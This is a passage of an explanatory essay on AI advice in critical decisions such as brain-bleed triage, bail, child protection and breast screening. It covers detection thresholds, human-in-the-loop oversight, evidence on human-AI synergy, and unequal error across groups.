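# AI advice in critical decisions: weighing benefit against risk, and where humans must keep control

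## How AI advice enters a critical decision

A decision is critical if an error could cause serious or irreversible harm to someone's life, health, liberty or livelihood. Examples include a surgeon's decision to open a skull, a judge's decision to refuse bail, and the decisions of people who run electricity grids, railways and air traffic. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls the operators' decisions critical because safety, health and economic stability depend on these networks. It adds that operators often have to choose from a very large set of possible actions in very little time.

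AI advice is an output (a label, score, ranking or recommendation) that goes to a person who then makes the decision. Under full automation, the output takes effect without a person deciding.

For example, a patient might arrive at an emergency department confused after a fall. A CT scanner takes X-ray slices of the head, software searches them for bleeding inside the skull and flags the scan as suspicious, and a doctor decides on treatment. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) cites death rates of up to 40% within 30 days of such a bleed, particularly when diagnosis or treatment comes late. A missed bleed could lead a doctor to give clot-dissolving drugs, which can kill a patient who is bleeding, while a false alarm could keep those drugs from a patient whose stroke comes from a blocked artery, some of whom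 they help.

Whether software advises or automates depends on how a hospital uses it, and one product can do both. Suppose a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading scans) checks every scan the software flags, but nobody checks the scans it clears. A human then makes the decision for patients with flagged scans, with AI advice, while the software's result is final for everyone else. The hospital can still truthfully report that a radiologist reviews the software's findings.

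### Four stages at which software can shape the choice

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, can help locate this influence. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four stages that a designer can each automate to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. They also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and the head scan shows this from the first stage on.

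In a busy radiology department, gathering information depends largely on the order in which scans are read. Triage software moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes one deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. The software therefore determines whose scan a doctor sees next before anyone has asked it about treatment. If it misses a bleed, that patient's scan is delayed because it now waits behind all the flagged ones.

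At the second stage, the software interprets the image. The system that Tombach and colleagues tested colours in the area of suspected bleeding, names the type of bleed and attaches a confidence score. The colour lets a doctor check the finding quickly, but it also draws her attention to one part of the scan before she has looked at the rest. The named type can affect which test comes next. When no injury explains it, bleeding into the space around the brain often comes from a burst aneurysm, so a doctor who accepts that label will typically order a further scan of the blood vessels. About one in six of the system's labels for this type of bleed were wrong.

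When most people talk about AI advice, they mean the choosing stage, where the software recommends surgery, say, or transfer to a specialist hospital. The form of the advice matters here as well as its content. If the software gives a single recommendation, the doctor is left to accept or reject it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an alternative from the power sector called GridOptions. They identify it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a company that runs a transmission grid. It presents evidence for and against a range of options, so operators have to use their own expertise. Even so, a hurried operator may never consider an option that the software didn't generate.

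Software can also begin acting on its advice before the doctor has decided, by alerting a surgical team or filling in an order. For blocked arteries in the brain, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* reports that AI detection was associated with a 22-minute cut in the time from scan to team notification. This is valuable when the software is right, but when it is wrong, the doctor has to stand down a team that is already on its way, which is harder than not calling it in the first place.

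Throughout all this the doctor's signature is the only one on the treatment order. Formally she has decided everything.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

A person's role in such a decision is usually described as in the loop, on the loop or in command. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, gives the example of a pilot who uses an AI system to identify a target, then decides to engage and explicitly authorises each stage. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, as when hospital software summons the surgical team and the doctor can cancel the call. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) defines humans in command as those who determine the high-level functioning of the AI. In the hospital, these are the managers and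 senior doctors who decide whether to use the software at all, and for which patients.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list all three as ways to achieve proper oversight. "In the loop" is the phrase that has caught on most. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces it as far as US nuclear policy. That policy forbids executive agencies to use AI to take the human out of the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" is well chosen because it extends the rule to the early stages of a decision, where advice has much of its influence. DiNapoli grants that the concept has appeal and describes it as a simplified account of how people relate to automated processes.

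Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) are much harsher in *Humanwashing*, where they argue that the phrase "in the loop" confuses two meanings. In an engineer's control loop, a controller receives information from sensors and sends instructions back to the machinery, so a person in that loop steers. In everyday speech, a person kept "in the loop" receives information but isn't expected to act on it. A hospital, court or vendor can keep a person informed in this everyday sense and let the public believe that person has control. The law gives them an incentive to do this. Wilson and colleagues point out that some European data-protection rights cover only decisions based "solely on automated processing", so including a nominal human may be enough to avoid them.

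Their complaint about the metaphor may be overdone, since "in the loop" does mean that a person's approval is necessary, but the phrase leaves out most of what one would need to know to tell who controls the outcome. Suppose that in one hospital, the doctor reads the scan and records her finding before she sees the software's result. In another, the doctor opens a scan that already has a coloured patch and a completed treatment order, which she can approve with a single click, and forty more scans are waiting. Both hospitals have a human in the loop, so to find out who controls the outcome in each, Wilson and colleagues would ask who goes first, what happens by default, what the person can see, when she can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. Lawyers and philosophers have a more demanding standard, meaningful human control, which requires more than a person's presence.

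### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

In both hospitals, the doctor cannot change one influence on the outcome, because somebody fixed it before the patient arrived. It concerns the software's two kinds of error, which are a miss, when it fails to flag a bleed, and a false alarm, when it flags a scan without one.

Tombach and colleagues ran their system on 2,960 head scans from a German university hospital, of which 314 showed a bleed. The software flagged 294 of these and missed 20. It cleared 2,545 of the 2,646 scans without a bleed and raised a false alarm on the other 101. Its sensitivity, the share of real bleeds it flagged, was 93.6%, and its specificity, the share of bleed-free scans it cleared, was 96.2%. When a flag appears, the doctor wants to know how likely it is to be right, which neither figure measures. Of the software's 395 flags, 101 were false alarms, or about one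 in four, despite the high specificity. Bleeds are uncommon, so even a small error rate on the many scans without one produces a lot of false alarms relative to correct flags.

Software of this kind computes a score for each scan and warns the doctor if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer missed bleeds but more false alarms, for instance on scans that seem to show a bleed because the patient moved or has calcium deposits in the brain.

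An older system shows the exchange clearly, because its developers published results for two thresholds on the same scans. Chilamkurthy, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Development and Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Critical Findings*, tested it on 21,095 head scans from India, 2,494 of them with bleeds. Their published rates translate into these approximate counts:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bleeds found | Bleeds missed | False alarms |
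|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.1% | 73.0% | 2,246 | 248 | 5,032 |
| High | 83.5% | 90.0% | 2,082 | 412 | 1,853 |

Raising the threshold from the low setting to the high one spares the radiologists 3,179 false alarms but misses 164 more bleeds, which is about 19 false alarms avoided for each additional missed bleed. If these are the only two settings available, the low one is better only for someone who thinks a missed bleed is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. More scans can't settle how much worse a missed bleed is. That depends on how much harm a false alarm does in a given hospital (it might take a minute of a radiologist's time, or delay another patient who really is bleeding by an hour) and on how much weight one gives to rare, severe harms relative to frequent, minor ones. The choice of threshold therefore builds a value judgement into the advice before any doctor sees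 it.

The developer is usually the first to choose how to balance missed cases against false alarms. Tombach and colleagues report that the developers of their system deliberately favoured sensitivity, because the system was meant to sort scans and they wanted to avoid wrongly sorting a patient as healthy. They then also tried treating every result with a confidence score below 60% as suspicious. This led to three fewer misses and 73 more scans for radiologists to review, or about 24 extra readings for each additional bleed caught. Many people would accept that trade, but it might be too much work for a radiologist covering a night shift alone. Other vendors choose a different balance. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared three AI services in routine use and found that the most sensitive had significantly lower specificity than the other two.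 A hospital that picks one of these services is also choosing a ratio of misses to false alarms, even if nobody discusses it during the purchase.

Better software eases the trade-off between missed bleeds and false alarms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 51 studies and found an average sensitivity of 94.5% and specificity of 95.3%. These results are well ahead of the 2018 system's at either setting, though the studies used different patients and scanners. Products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration averaged 90.7% and 95.8%, so they still missed nearly one bleed in ten. A lower threshold would catch some of those bleeds but cause more false alarms.

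Doctors have thresholds too, and they differ widely. When Chilamkurthy and colleagues had three senior radiologists look for fractures of the skull vault, one found every fracture that the majority of the three agreed on, with some false alarms, while another found 41% of them with almost no false alarms. But a doctor can adjust her threshold for each patient, becoming more suspicious when the patient is old and takes blood thinners, while the software applies the same threshold to everyone until someone changes it.

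### Too much trust and too little

The threshold's effect on patients depends on how the doctor responds to the flag. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence, produces two kinds of error. The doctor may act on a flag she should have questioned, and treat one of the 101 false alarms in the German scans as a bleed. Or she may take the absence of a flag as proof that nothing is wrong, and send home one of the 20 patients whose bleeds the software missed. The second error is harder to guard against because no flag prompts a second look.

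The opposite failing is to reject good advice, which researchers call under-reliance. In the German scans, the software found 12 bleeds that the radiologists' original reports had missed or left out. A doctor in the habit of dismissing flags would still have missed them. It is easy to form that habit when one flag in four is false, and lowering the threshold to catch more bleeds gives her more reason to form it. A system that is almost always right has the reverse effect, because it gives her little reason to keep checking. A hospital therefore cannot work out from the software's sensitivity and specificity alone how many patients the doctor and the software together will treat correctly.

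Anyone considering an AI advice system for a doctor, a judge or a commander has to decide whether the advice is worth its risks and what the human must keep control of.

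## Benefit: what AI advice adds to a decision

The benefit of AI advice is the difference between the outcome when a person decides with it and the outcome under a stated alternative. The 12 brain bleeds that software found and German radiologists' reports left out therefore count as a benefit only if a doctor sees the flag, believes it and changes the treatment, and the patient does better as a result.

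### Three comparators

Whether AI advice helps depends on whether the human with AI is compared with the human alone, the AI alone, or the better of the two. Doing better than the human alone is called augmentation, and doing better than both is called synergy.

The two measures can come far apart. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. These are the results for two of them:

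| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Against human alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

With AI advice, people judged the hotel reviews 14 points more accurately than they did alone, but 4 points less accurately than the AI did alone. The result can truthfully be presented as a gain or a loss, depending on which comparison is used.

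Which comparator to use depends on the available alternatives. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the hospital can only choose between a doctor with AI and a doctor without it, so it should measure augmentation before buying. Synergy is still worth knowing, because a negative figure shows how much accuracy the hospital gives up by keeping the doctor in charge. There may be good reasons to accept that loss.

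### What hundreds of experiments found

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of experiments with generative AI, is the largest collection of evidence on both measures. As of October 26, 2026, it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. On average, the experiments showed augmentation, meaning that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. These showed no synergy on average, because people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

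Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. A small correction keeps it from overstating effects in small samples. Suppose unaided doctors average 70 points on a diagnostic test, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.53 would mean that doctors with AI average 75.3 points, so a typical doctor with AI would outscore about 70% of the unaided doctors if the scores follow a bell curve. A g of −0.35 would mean that doctors with AI average 3.5 points less than whichever scored higher, the unaided doctors or the AI alone.

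Because g has no unit, researchers can use it to pool test scores, error rates and completion times. But half a standard deviation in the quality of an advertisement then counts the same as half a standard deviation in missed tumours, and no one can convert a g of 0.53 into a number of patients.

The same team's 2024 meta-analysis had found the same pattern in 370 effect sizes from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes the pattern more credible. The confidence intervals of the two synergy figures overlap, so the difference between them is not good evidence that people have become worse at working with AI. The 2026 figure also shrinks to −0.20 without 8 outliers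 among the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone.

Results vary widely around these averages, and much of the variation depends on whether the humans or the AI are better at the task. In the 2024 data, synergy was positive (g = 0.46) where the humans alone outperformed the AI and negative (g = −0.54) where the AI alone outperformed the humans. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are worse than the AI can't tell and overrule it when they shouldn't. Yet augmentation was large (g = 0.74) where the AI was better, and the 2026 analysis also found more augmentation in those cases. The largest improvements over unaided humans therefore tend to come from tasks on which the AI alone would have done even better.

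Clinical studies show a similar split. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examined seven and found synergy in three. The clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI in those three studies and less accurate in the other four. The largest gain came in a small study of spinal fractures, where orthopaedists scored 79% alone and 88% with AI, which scored 78% by itself. Combining two sources of nearly equal accuracy can produce a gain this large if they make different mistakes and the correct answer is usually chosen when they disagree.

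How people and AI divide the work seems to matter too. In most experiments on decisions, both judge the whole case, and the human must then reconcile the two answers. The 2026 analysis found more augmentation and more synergy where the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. This result is promising for designers but not yet established. It is an association across experiments that also differed in other ways, and the 2024 analysis, which had only three experiments of this kind, found an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

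AI agents carried out every stage of the 2026 analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers, which is an unusual weakness. The human authors checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check. A second AI from a different company agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose extracted data it checked. This is reassuring about copying errors, but less so about studies the search missed or mistakes both AIs would make. Smaller experiments also reported larger augmentation, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

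The analysis's scope is a bigger limitation for critical decisions. It covers only generative AI, so it leaves out the image classifiers and risk scores that hospitals and courts have used for years, and it mixes decisions with writing and other creative work. About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis concerned decisions, so those older figures are arguably the better guide for a radiologist or a judge.

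### New information, minus double counting

It may seem odd that accurate advice can leave a person worse off than no advice, since she could always ignore it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain this by splitting the benefit into two parts:

*benefit over the human alone = value of the AI's new information − cost of using it badly*

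The first part is the improvement that a perfect reasoner would get from the advice, given everything the human already knows. It can be much larger or much smaller than one would expect from the AI's accuracy. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients, where a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Among 100,000 patients, 100 have the disease. Working alone, either would flag 70 of them and 999 healthy people, so a flagged patient would have only a 6.5% chance of being ill. But if the two use different evidence and make their errors independently, both will flag 49 of the sick patients and only about 10 of the healthy ones. A patient flagged by both then has an 83% chance of being ill, which could well justify a treatment that neither flag would justify alone.

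Now suppose the AI has learned to read the same X-ray the way the doctor does, and makes the same mistakes. Its flag then adds no new information, and the patient's chance of being ill is still 6.5%. If she takes the agreement as independent confirmation, she will believe the chance is 83% and may treat someone who is very likely healthy. This error is called correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues study it as the loss from using advice badly.

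They then work out what happens as the AI improves. In their model, the human and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity from pieces of evidence. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. The table applies their formulas to an overlap of two-thirds and gives the expected squared error, so lower is better. Precision measures how closely evidence tracks the truth. The human's evidence and the background knowledge that the human and the AI share each have a precision of 1.

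| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI, double counting | Human with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The weak AI in the first row slightly increases the error. Its new information could cut the error by 0.017, but double counting adds 0.024. When the AI is as good as the human, the two together beat either alone. The strong AI in the last row helps the human most, but the human with its advice still does worse than the AI alone. The meta-analyses found the same pattern where the AI outperformed the human.

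The overlap between the AI's evidence and the human's determines which of these outcomes are possible. If less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps, even a weak AI helps someone who counts the shared evidence twice. If more than half does, the AI must exceed a certain level of precision to help them. With the values used here, an overlap above three-quarters rules out synergy however good the AI becomes. A hospital choosing between two products may therefore do better with the less accurate one if it picks up what the hospital's doctors tend to miss.

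The model is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the overlap in a real hospital or court. It also assumes that the human knows exactly how accurate the AI is and makes only this one mistake, whereas real doctors also dismiss good advice. Amin and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable AI will eventually do better alone than with a human, but this holds only if the human never learns to use the AI better.

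Some evidence suggests that people can learn to use AI advice better. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment lasted one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Synergy was negative when participants got explanations from the AI but no feedback (g = −0.31), and positive when they got both (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range for the second estimate includes zero. No experiment in the set randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could account for the result. If the finding holds, it is a problem for critical decisions in which feedback is unavailable. For example, a judge who denies bail never learns what the defendant would have done if released.

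### Measuring outcomes in court and in child protection

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows which hotel reviews are fake, but researchers who study bail decisions, like the judges who make them, can see only part of the answer. Nobody can observe how a person would have behaved under a decision that the judge didn't make.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a risk score's recommendations changed a judge's error rate, even though some errors can't be observed. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chose between releasing people on a signature and demanding cash bail, and in randomly selected cases also saw a recommendation from the risk score. The judge could err by releasing someone on a signature who then offended, which the researchers can observe, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would not have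 offended, which they can't. Because the cases with recommendations were chosen at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released. That unknown share cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's, so the researchers can estimate the difference without knowing either rate.

The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had, so the advice had some influence, but it didn't significantly change the error rate. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated limits on how well it would have done. It would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, in particular by demanding cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble.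 These are interim data from one county, but the review *Man and Machine* (2026) also concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Child protection is a more hopeful case. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in a US county where teams of social workers have minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score also did better than the score alone would have, but they could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible.

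This result can fit the theory of overlap even though the score used only past records that the workers could already look up. They probably had no time to take those records in. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to what it left out, such as changes in the family's circumstances. Overlap therefore depends on what a person has absorbed by the time she decides, so a summary of available records can give new information to someone in a hurry.

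### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that AI advice can help in routine medicine comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and two read those scored as high-risk.

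Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?* that radiologists with AI had earlier been shown to find 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading work. But a screening programme can find more cancers without preventing much harm if the additional ones grow slowly and it still misses the dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening result and the next appointment and are often aggressive.

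*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for those screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

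Gommers and colleagues designed their trial to test whether screening with AI led to at most 20% more interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, than screening without it. The result met that standard. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish the 12% reduction announced in news reports such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). A cautious conclusion is that, compared with radiologists working without AI, those using it did a little over half as much reading, found more cancers and probably missed no more dangerous ones. That is a substantial benefit for a country short of radiologists, even if AI has no effect on interval cancers.

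Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours at the start, so many of the additional cancers must be ones that would otherwise have surfaced at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer early may save a woman's life, but if it would never have surfaced, she is treated for a disease that would not have harmed her. MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, as Sánchez points out, so its results don't show how many of the additional cancers are of each kind.

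The trial also did not include AI reading alone, so it could not test for synergy. But its success fits the finding on division of labour, since the software determined how much human attention each mammogram should get, a job no radiologist was doing before.

### Stethoscopes in British surgeries

An AI stethoscope failed to improve the main outcome of the TRICORDER trial in British general practice. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, and three algorithms then check the recording for signs of a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) or valve disease. A separate study of 357 patients, which Hinze describes in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, gave good reason to expect a benefit. In that study, an AI stethoscope detected 12 of 13 cases of significant valve disease, while an ordinary stethoscope detected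 6. However, trained study coordinators rather than busy family doctors operated the AI device.

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 practices to receive the device, with training, or to carry on as usual. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate in the others (0.86 to 1.02). The data are compatible with an increase of at most about 2%. Detection of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not rise significantly either.

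The researchers' main explanation is that many doctors hardly used the AI stethoscope. The 96 practices had 701,933 registered patients and recorded 12,725 examinations, fewer than two for every hundred patients. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it only rarely after 12 months. One of the lead researchers says in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that the device added steps to the consultation and fitted poorly with electronic patient records. False alarms may also have discouraged doctors, since about two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have the condition.

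Months before the full results came out, newspapers had reported that the device doubled the detection of heart failure. That figure came from a different comparison in the same trial, between patients examined with the device and similar patients in the other practices. The examined patients had 2.33 times as many diagnoses of heart failure and 3.45 times as many of atrial fibrillation. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains the problem with this comparison in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). The trial assigned the stethoscope to practices at random, but the TRICORDER protocol let doctors choose which patients to examine with it, and they presumably used it when they already suspected heart trouble. The researchers tried to match patients for such differences, but they could trace only about half of those examined, and no matching can fully account for a doctor's hunch.

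A health service deciding whether to buy the device for every practice needs the first comparison, which counts all patients, whether or not anyone examined them with the device, and shows no measurable benefit from buying it. The second suggests that the device might help if doctors used it regularly, but only another trial could confirm that. In the child protection trial, by contrast, the teams consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions, and it came up in a meeting they were already holding.

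### What a claim of benefit must state

Whether AI advice improves decisions depends on what they are compared with. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The advice therefore did little or nothing to improve on doctors working alone, and having a doctor make the diagnosis with the model's help lowered the score by 16 points compared with using the model alone.

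The claim must also specify who received the decisions and who made them. The radiologists in the MASAI trial were moderately to highly experienced and worked in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. A clinic with junior staff could gain more, because they have more to learn from the software, or less, because they are worse at spotting its mistakes.

Studies of AI advice should measure outcomes as close as possible to what patients or defendants care about. In one colonoscopy trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Much of the gain came from growths of 5 millimetres or less, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people later developed cancer.

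Finally, the claim must state how many people had access to the advice, how often they consulted it and how long they kept doing so. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reported that the device was tried on 12,725 patients across 205 British GP practices, although only 96 of those practices had it. A complete claim would be that giving practices an AI stethoscope did not detectably increase heart failure diagnoses within a year compared with routine care, and that most of the practices given one largely stopped using it during that year.

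## Ethical concerns: which are costs and which are limits

AI advice can improve decisions on average while still wronging some of the people affected. The remaining mistakes may fall mostly on one group. Someone harmed by a decision may be unable to find out why it was made, and it may be unclear who should answer for a mistake. Greater accuracy alone doesn't settle any of these concerns. Anyone weighing the advice has to ask whether enough benefit could outweigh these concerns, or whether some of them rule the advice out however useful it is.

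### Unequal error

Error is unequal when a system, or a person using it, makes a particular kind of mistake more often for one group than for another. Suppose a hospital updates its triage software. Of its next 10,000 patients, 9,000 belong to one group and 1,000 to another, and the developer had few examples from the smaller group. In each group, one patient in ten has the disease.

| Patients | Missed, old | Missed, new | False alarms, old | False alarms, new | Accuracy, old | Accuracy, new |
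|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 180 | 90 | 810 | 405 | 89% | 94.5% |
| Smaller group | 20 | 35 | 90 | 45 | 89% | 92% |
| Everyone | 200 | 125 | 900 | 450 | 89% | 94.25% |

The new software makes about half as many mistakes as the old version and misses 75 fewer patients overall. But of the 100 people in the smaller group who have the disease, it misses 35, up from 20. The hospital could overlook this even if it checked accuracy for each group, because the smaller group also has 45 fewer false alarms, which more than offset the 15 additional misses and raise its accuracy.

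It is hard to say whether avoiding 90 misses in the larger group justifies those 15 in the smaller one, but the hospital may not have to choose. If it used the new software for the larger group and kept the old software for the smaller one, it would miss 110 patients in all, fewer than with either version alone, and neither group would have more misses than before. Discrimination law might restrict sorting patients this way, but the hospital should at least look for such an option before it decides that the benefit justifies the harm.

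Not every inequality has a remedy of this kind. Suppose police will rearrest 200 of 1,000 defendants in one group and 400 of 1,000 in another. A risk score identifies 70% of the future rearrests in each group, and 70% of its warnings are right in each group. It therefore gives 140 correct warnings and 60 false ones in the first group, and 280 correct warnings and 120 false ones in the second. The false warnings fall on 7.5% of the 800 people in the first group who will not be rearrested, but on 20% of the 600 in the second. As long as the rearrest rates differ, no imperfect score can make all three percentages equal across the groups.

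Computer scientists call this the impossibility of fairness. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, interprets it as a conflict between notions of equality as well as between statistics. One could require a given score to mean the same thing for everybody, or ask why the groups have different rearrest rates, which may depend as much on where police patrol as on who commits crimes.

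Going back to unaided judges doesn't remove the problem of unequal error. In *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023) estimate that a risk tool called the VPRAI almost never flags a defendant who would have caused no trouble, but that the share of real failures it catches differs by race. They also estimate that judges' wrongful detention rates were 39.7% for white defendants and 51.4% for Black defendants. These figures depend on a statistical model, but if they are roughly right, a rule against all unequal error would disqualify the judges as well as the tool. A workable limit has to be narrower. It might forbid only inequality that an institution could have avoided, or inequality beyond a stated size.

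### How people use scores about different groups

A score that treats groups fairly by some measure can still lead to unfair decisions if people respond to it differently depending on whom it describes. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) was an early test of this. The researchers recruited 554 members of the public online and asked each to estimate how likely 25 real defendants were to miss court or be rearrested before trial. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a risk score.

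The score made predictions more accurate for both Black and white defendants. But when it was higher than people's unaided estimates, it influenced predictions about Black defendants 25.9% more strongly than predictions about white defendants. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score did in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Race did not significantly predict whether participants went above the score once Green and Chen controlled for factors such as earlier arrests and convictions. The score already included a defendant's record, so participants who raised their estimate because of that record were counting it twice. Black defendants had longer records on average, so the double counting affected them more.

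In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether a score also changes how much people care about risk. They had 2,140 members of the public either predict risks or make decisions about bail and government home-improvement loans. In the bail cases, the score slightly reduced detention overall and raised the accuracy of decisions from 56.7% to 58.4%, but the gap between Black and white detention rates grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. Participants who saw the score were more sensitive to risk. They were 6.3 points less likely to detain someone they thought had a 30% chance of failure, and 8.7 points more likely to detain someone they put at 60%.

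The loan results are more striking, because seeing the score lowered people's average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet they rejected about as many applicants as before. Green and Chen calculate that rejections would have fallen from about 22% to 15% if participants had kept weighing risk as they did without the score. Participants didn't seem to notice that they were weighing risk differently. If officials reacted the same way, buying a prediction tool would make lending policy stricter without anyone having voted for it.

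These experiments are now several years old, and none of the participants was a judge or a loan officer. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) already called the evidence from such studies mixed, because an experiment by Dressel and Farid had found no effect of race on people's predictions. Later evidence from courts is mixed too. Albright (2023) found that recommendations of lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some decision-makers followed the recommendations more than others. But in the Dane County bail trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm's advice had no significant effect on the judge's errors about white or non-white arrestees. They also found that the algorithm alone would have made significantly more errors about non-white arrestees than the judge did.

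*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 50 doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. Advice from GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by about 18 percentage points in both groups. That is encouraging, but with one case and 25 doctors per video, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

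The wording of the advice may matter as much as who receives it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between sending medical help and sending police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their choices showed no bias. When a biased system recommended an action, both groups sent police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged features of the case, their choices stayed unbiased. An institution can therefore cause or prevent unequal treatment by changing how its software words advice, even if the software's accuracy stays the same.

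### Reasons and the chance to contest them

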